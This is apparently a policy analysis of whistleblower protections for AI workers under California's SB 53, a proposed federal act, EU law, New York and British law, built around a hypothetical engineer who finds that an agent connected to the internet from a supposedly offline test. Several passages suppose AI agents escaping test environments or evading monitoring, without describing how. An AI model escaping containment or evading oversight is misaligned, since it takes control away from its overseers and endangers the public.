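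Evaluators whom a company hires before a release get better access but face more restrictions. OpenAI told the institute that pre-release results are confidential and that evaluators need its approval to publish them. Once the model is public, evaluators can test it again and publish without approval. METR said that OpenAI's redactions to one METR report had not changed the report's conclusions. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review in which the company may remove material. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries and has the final say over them.

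Companies need some control over what evaluators disclose, because an evaluator may learn about an unfixed weakness or an unannounced design. But an evaluator might also discover that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Under these terms, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public, and OpenAI might prefer to wait until after the launch. The contract should at least let the evaluator tell a regulator immediately, without asking first.

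## AI whistleblower laws and bills

American workers usually cannot go to court to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate, so they have to rely on statutes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August 2026 the European Union began protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act. A federal US law has been proposed but not passed. All three set conditions on who reports, what they report, whom they tell and what they believe, and a worker who fails any one of these conditions can lose protection.

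### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used or intend to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could publicly identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown with newer models, but companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so workers may not know whether the law covers their employer.

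Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 created new legal duties for AI developers, which expanded the range of violations their employees can report. It gave only "covered employees", whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the right to report a danger that breaks no law.

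It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI points out that anyone in information security could qualify, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. But a court could instead limit the term to a small safety team. The test engineer who found an agent online probably qualifies, since assessing models is her job, while a product designer who came across the same log by accident probably does not.

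In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, two industry groups among its opponents, and three more groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. According to the analysis, some of these organizations may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

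### What they can report

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a violation of the law's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that stems from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

The first ground is hard to use for a near miss, because the danger must reach the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. The model must also be helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not count lost equity value as damage. If an agent broke into a listed company, caused damage that cost $200 million to repair and reduced the company's market value by $5 billion,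 only the $200 million would count.

The test engineer's agent may well have evaded control. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that this created a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a log of one unauthorised connection might not be enough.

The second ground may suit her better. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. Suppose her company committed in its framework to run dangerous tests offline. The log would then be evidence that the company broke its framework, and therefore the law, even if the agent did no harm. She could report that without estimating deaths. The product designer could do the same under section 1102.5.

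This gives the company some control over what its staff can safely report. If the framework promised only "appropriate containment", the engineer would have a much weaker case. Precise promises give employees more to report, so developers have an unfortunate incentive to make vague ones.

### Where they can report it

Covered employees can report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

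The state's Office of Emergency Services is missing from that list, although it receives incident reports from developers and the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where anyone can submit a critical safety incident confidentially. If an engineer reports a violation of law there, section 1102.5 should protect her because the Office is a government agency. But if she reports only a catastrophic danger, SB 53's own protection doesn't appear to apply, even though she might reasonably assume that the portal is the safest place to report. Legislators could fix this by adding the Office to the list.

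It is also unclear what the recipients could do with a report. LawAI finds that the Office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Engineers therefore have good reason to doubt that a report would lead to a fix.

A large developer must also send monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel, so the channel needs a way to send replies. The developer need not send its quarterly reports for officers and directors to anyone the reporter accuses of wrongdoing. If companies send informative updates, these rules address people's doubt that reporting will achieve anything as well as their fear of retaliation.

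An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An honest engineer who misread a log could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager worked out who she was and punished her.

Employers must remind covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice or by sending one every year that staff must acknowledge. Luskin (2025) welcomes this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Such a notice would have helped the AI employee who said in a survey that she knew of no government channel.

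### What a wronged employee can win

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, but lawyers disagree about what an employee can recover if she wins. *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), a law-firm commentary, describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. LawAI expects damages as well. The act mentions only injunctions and fees, but it makes its remedies cumulative with those under other state laws, so an employee who reported a violation can also sue under section 1102.5. It is less certain whether someone who reported only a danger can do so, and a court will probably have to decide.

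The injunction could be worth more to an AI engineer than damages. A judge can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the engineer has $1.5 million in unvested shares that vest evenly over three years, losing her job would cost her $1 million of them during a two-year lawsuit. An order that kept her employed would let the shares keep vesting, and nobody would have to estimate their value later. But the company could still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her report, and it might argue that this includes copying a confidential log.

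California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's revenue. The maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million.

### Secrecy and enforcement so far

SB 53 exempts both employees' and companies' reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must also share developers' assessments of risks from internal use only with staff who need to see them.

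The Attorney General or the Office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list does not include the reporter's identity, although the Attorney General must protect employees' confidentiality in the annual statistics. An engineer whose report goes to a legislative committee would therefore depend on someone choosing to remove the details that identify her.

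Those statistics begin in 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many employees have used the law. The public disputes so far concern developers' own duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. An outsider could notice that without help from staff, because the assessments would have been on a public website.

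The state has also investigated the Hugging Face breach. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions wider monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California law. The state announced its November lawsuit against OpenAI in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In the complaint's caption, the Attorney General cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit shows how a court would treat an employee punished for whistleblowing.

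### Applying SB 53 to the October 2026 dispute

NPR reports that OpenAI and the three safety researchers disagree about why the company dismissed them, but a claim under SB 53 would also depend on narrower questions.

Tomek Korbak had investigated the Hugging Face breach, so he was very probably a covered employee. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and probably was too. Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team, and whether she was covered might depend on how broadly a court read "covered employee".

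Who received the information is a bigger obstacle to protection under SB 53. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. METR is neither a public authority nor a superior at OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't protect what he told it, even if talking to METR was his job. If any of the three had raised the same matters with a manager first, SB 53 could protect that conversation. The researchers wrote their letter to OpenAI's safety committees after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them.

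Whether the law protects a disclosure also depends on its subject. An argument that future models should remain easy to monitor is about policy and might not describe a "specific and substantial" danger. A warning that a particular gap in monitoring had let agents escape, or that OpenAI had made a false statement about its safeguards, would be much closer to what the law protects.

If a protected disclosure by one of them contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

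So either side could be right about what happened and still lose. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for being frank with METR, it may not have broken SB 53. If OpenAI sincerely believed that he had mishandled information, but an earlier report to his manager also influenced the decision to dismiss him, it could lose unless it proved that it would have dismissed him for the mishandling alone.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

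Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. The House version is H.R. 3460. In June 2026 Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

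As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, at any company that pays them for work. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
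- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but not to the press.

The test engineer might be able to use the third category. If the machine that was supposed to be offline also held the model's weights, the open connection could have let a thief copy them. She could then report a security lapse without judging how dangerous the agent was or how well the company had responded. If the weights were stored elsewhere, she would have to rely on the second category, and the company could say that it had already closed the connection.

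### The Labor Department route

A worker would file a complaint with the Labor Department, which would use the same procedure and contributing-factor test as it does for aviation workers. If the Department took more than 180 days to decide, the worker could take the case to a jury trial in federal court.

Workers could misunderstand the bill's time limits. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, or longer in some cases. But a worker can go to court only after complaining to the Department, and the aviation procedure gives her 90 days to do that. An engineer who read only the court deadline and waited a year might be unable to use either route. Congress should state the deadline for complaining to the Department in the bill.

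A worker who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her legal costs. The test engineer stood to lose $500,000 in pay and $1.5 million in shares. Double back pay would give her $1 million, half of her total loss. She would receive $2.5 million if the court also awarded her the shares as ordinary damages, or $4 million if it counted them as pay and doubled them. Neither side could easily predict the award, because it depends so much on how judges treat equity.

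No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before she had sought relief. This would help a worker who had already spoken up, but one who was nervous about doing so might never learn that the clause in her contract was unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found that sweeping secrecy agreements deter reports even when courts would not enforce them. SB 53 is stronger here because it forbids developers from adopting such contracts for covered employees.

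The bill also protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure. A company could argue that an engineer who took a log without permission had acted unlawfully, and the bill does not specify how much evidence she may copy.

### The July 2026 proposals and employers' objections

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to change it considerably. They would delete "failure to appropriately respond", a phrase they say no federal whistleblower law has used. Under that wording, a worker would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response as appropriate. Without it, the bill would match a standard that has protected federal employees for decades.

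Employers could defend the phrase on the grounds that a company that finds a danger and fixes it promptly has done what the public wants. A regulator should consider the quality of that response when deciding whether to punish the company. But a court should still protect a worker from being dismissed for reporting the danger, because she has done nothing wrong either.

The second major change concerns outside evaluators, who are not the developer's employees or contractors and whose firms the developer might not pay. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also ban retaliation by any entity that can influence the evaluator's work through a contract. This would protect METR's staff, but not a researcher who tests a public chatbot through an ordinary account.

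Experience in finance shows the risk of defining too narrowly who a whistleblower law covers. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's contractors.

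Other proposals would make it easier to bring a claim or to survive one:

- Retaliation would be presumed if the employer punished a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Double back pay would expressly include equity.
- A worker at risk of losing a visa through retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
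- Judges could order temporary relief before a final decision.
- Workers could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but could not reveal classified information.

Employers have the strongest case against the 90-day presumption when it applies to people whose job is to raise concerns, because dismissing them at any time would probably fall within 90 days of a report. The company could still rebut the presumption, but it would need good records for every decision about these employees. The presumption would add little for the test engineer, since a dismissal soon after a rare report is already fairly strong evidence of retaliation.

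They could also object that strong protection encourages false reports, as it did among students in the Hamburg experiment. But the bill gives less reason to lie, because it doesn't make dismissal impossible. Protecting public disclosure is riskier, because nobody can take back a published security flaw. That risk would be lower if a rule protected warnings to the public but not disclosure of the technical details an attacker would need.

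Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, which is more likely to get a board's attention than California's $10,000. Their criminal penalties seem harder to justify. A manager who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most safety reports that the bill protects would describe such a danger, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. Managers might then avoid disciplining a worker who had made a report, even for serious misconduct.

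*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes other AI proposals in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None was law as of early December 2026. Such a regulator could make a report more likely to lead to a fix, but whoever made it would still need protection from retaliation. The SAFE AI draft would also put government evaluators inside companies. An engineer could speak to one of them without having to work out which agency to contact, although colleagues in a small office might notice.

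### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, a clause in the European Union's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act breaches. The directive sets minimum standards that member states put into national law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most rules for high-risk AI systems, but not the whistleblower clause. Postponing those rules would still affect reporters, because companies cannot breach rules that do not yet apply.

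The directive protects more kinds of people than either American text. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which would include the couples LawAI worries about if they worked in the EU.

Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if an authority has failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

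The worker's burden of proof is also lighter. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the harm.

But the report must concern a breach. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. An agent reaching the internet without harming anyone would probably not count as a serious incident. The engineer could argue that it revealed inadequate security or risk management, though this would be harder for an unreleased model because many of the Act's duties apply to models on the European market. Her job would also have to be governed by a member state's law, since the directive can do little for a worker dismissed in California.

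The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the Office on the tool, describe it as the first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. People can report anonymously and exchange messages with the Office afterwards. During the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet cover AI Act breaches as such, so anyone who reported one had to rely on secrecy or another law for protection.

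The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers a wider range of disclosures than the directive. It lists several signs of a healthy risk culture, including that a company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, even if no law has been broken. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code gives a dismissed worker no right to compensation. It would be most useful to a regulator questioning a company about repeated departures of safety staff.

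### New York and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours starting in January 2027. For protection from retaliation, New York workers must rely on an older law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It covers employees and many individual contractors who report a violation of law or a practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a danger to one person can be enough. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for workers who reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

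Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers many contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of health or safety dangers even when they break no law. Dismissal cases are harder to win than under laws that require the report to be only a contributing factor, because the British act requires it to be the main reason for the dismissal. A worker can ask a tribunal within seven days of dismissal to continue her pay until the hearing. Baroness Kramer and other members of Parliament have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower for all industries. It could help AI workers who don't know which regulator to approach, but its staff would need technical advice to understand evidence such as an engineer's log.

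### Who would be protected

The table shows whether each law or bill would protect an evaluator who works for a separate firm if the developer retaliates against her. It assumes she reported to a recipient approved by that law or bill.

| Law or proposal | Test engineer who found an agent online | Individual contractor | Outside evaluator | Employee warning of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
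| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 (in force) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the log shows a violation or a catastrophic danger | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No | Covered employees only, for catastrophic dangers |
| EU directive (in force for AI Act breaches) | Yes, in an EU job, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Yes, on the same terms | Probably, if her firm is a contractor or supplier | Generally no |
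| Federal bill as introduced | Yes, for a security lapse or a serious danger that the company mishandled | Yes, on the same terms | Probably not | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Federal bill with the July 2026 changes | Yes, for any substantial and specific danger | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, with a written access agreement | Yes |
| New York: section 740 (in force) | Yes, for a violation or a substantial and specific danger | Usually | Probably not | Yes |
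| Britain: Employment Rights Act (in force) | Yes, if she reasonably believes someone's safety is at risk | Often | Probably only against her own firm | Yes, for dangers to health, safety or the environment |

The last column is important for AI because legislators haven't yet made rules for many of its dangers. Suppose an employee believes that a new agent could disable a hospital's computers and kill about ten patients, and that releasing it would break no law. New York and Britain would protect her if she reported this to the right authority. California would not, because ten deaths fall below its threshold. The federal bill would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the EU directive would protect her only if she could connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act.

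A drawback of protecting reports of lawful dangers is that an authority may receive complaints that are really disagreements about how fast a company should move. The words "substantial and specific" help to filter these out. A general belief that AI will end badly is not specific enough, but an employee can meet the requirement by naming the agent, the weakness and the likely victim. California's threshold of 50 casualties instead filters reports by the size of the harm, which is much harder for a witness to judge from a log.

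### Which features have a track record

Several of these provisions come from older laws covering other industries. The contributing-factor test has long applied in aviation and finance, although federal complaint records don't show that workers covered by it clearly do better. American mine-safety law allows temporary reinstatement while a case continues. Congress provided double back pay for people who report financial wrongdoing to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

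The Commission also bans contracts that silence people. Sayidali and colleagues report that it brought a record number of cases over them in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty, yet companies keep writing them. An AI law that copied the rule would therefore need an agency to read contracts and fine companies over them. California forbids such contracts for covered employees, but the state would have to request them to know whether developers had complied.

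Other features are new, or untested in AI industry disputes. It is unclear how courts will decide who is a "covered employee", what evidence makes it reasonable to believe a catastrophic risk exists, or when a company has responded "appropriately". California's monthly updates resemble the feedback that hospital staff and nurses say they want, but a company could comply by sending the person who made the report one sentence saying that its investigation continues. The Attorney General's annual statistics could show how often employees use the law, but not whether the updates satisfied them.

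None of these laws or bills offers the limited immunity that aviation gives to people who report their own inadvertent mistakes. Legislators could add a narrow version for workers and developers that covers inadvertent errors reported within a few days and, as in aviation, excludes gross negligence and wilful violations.
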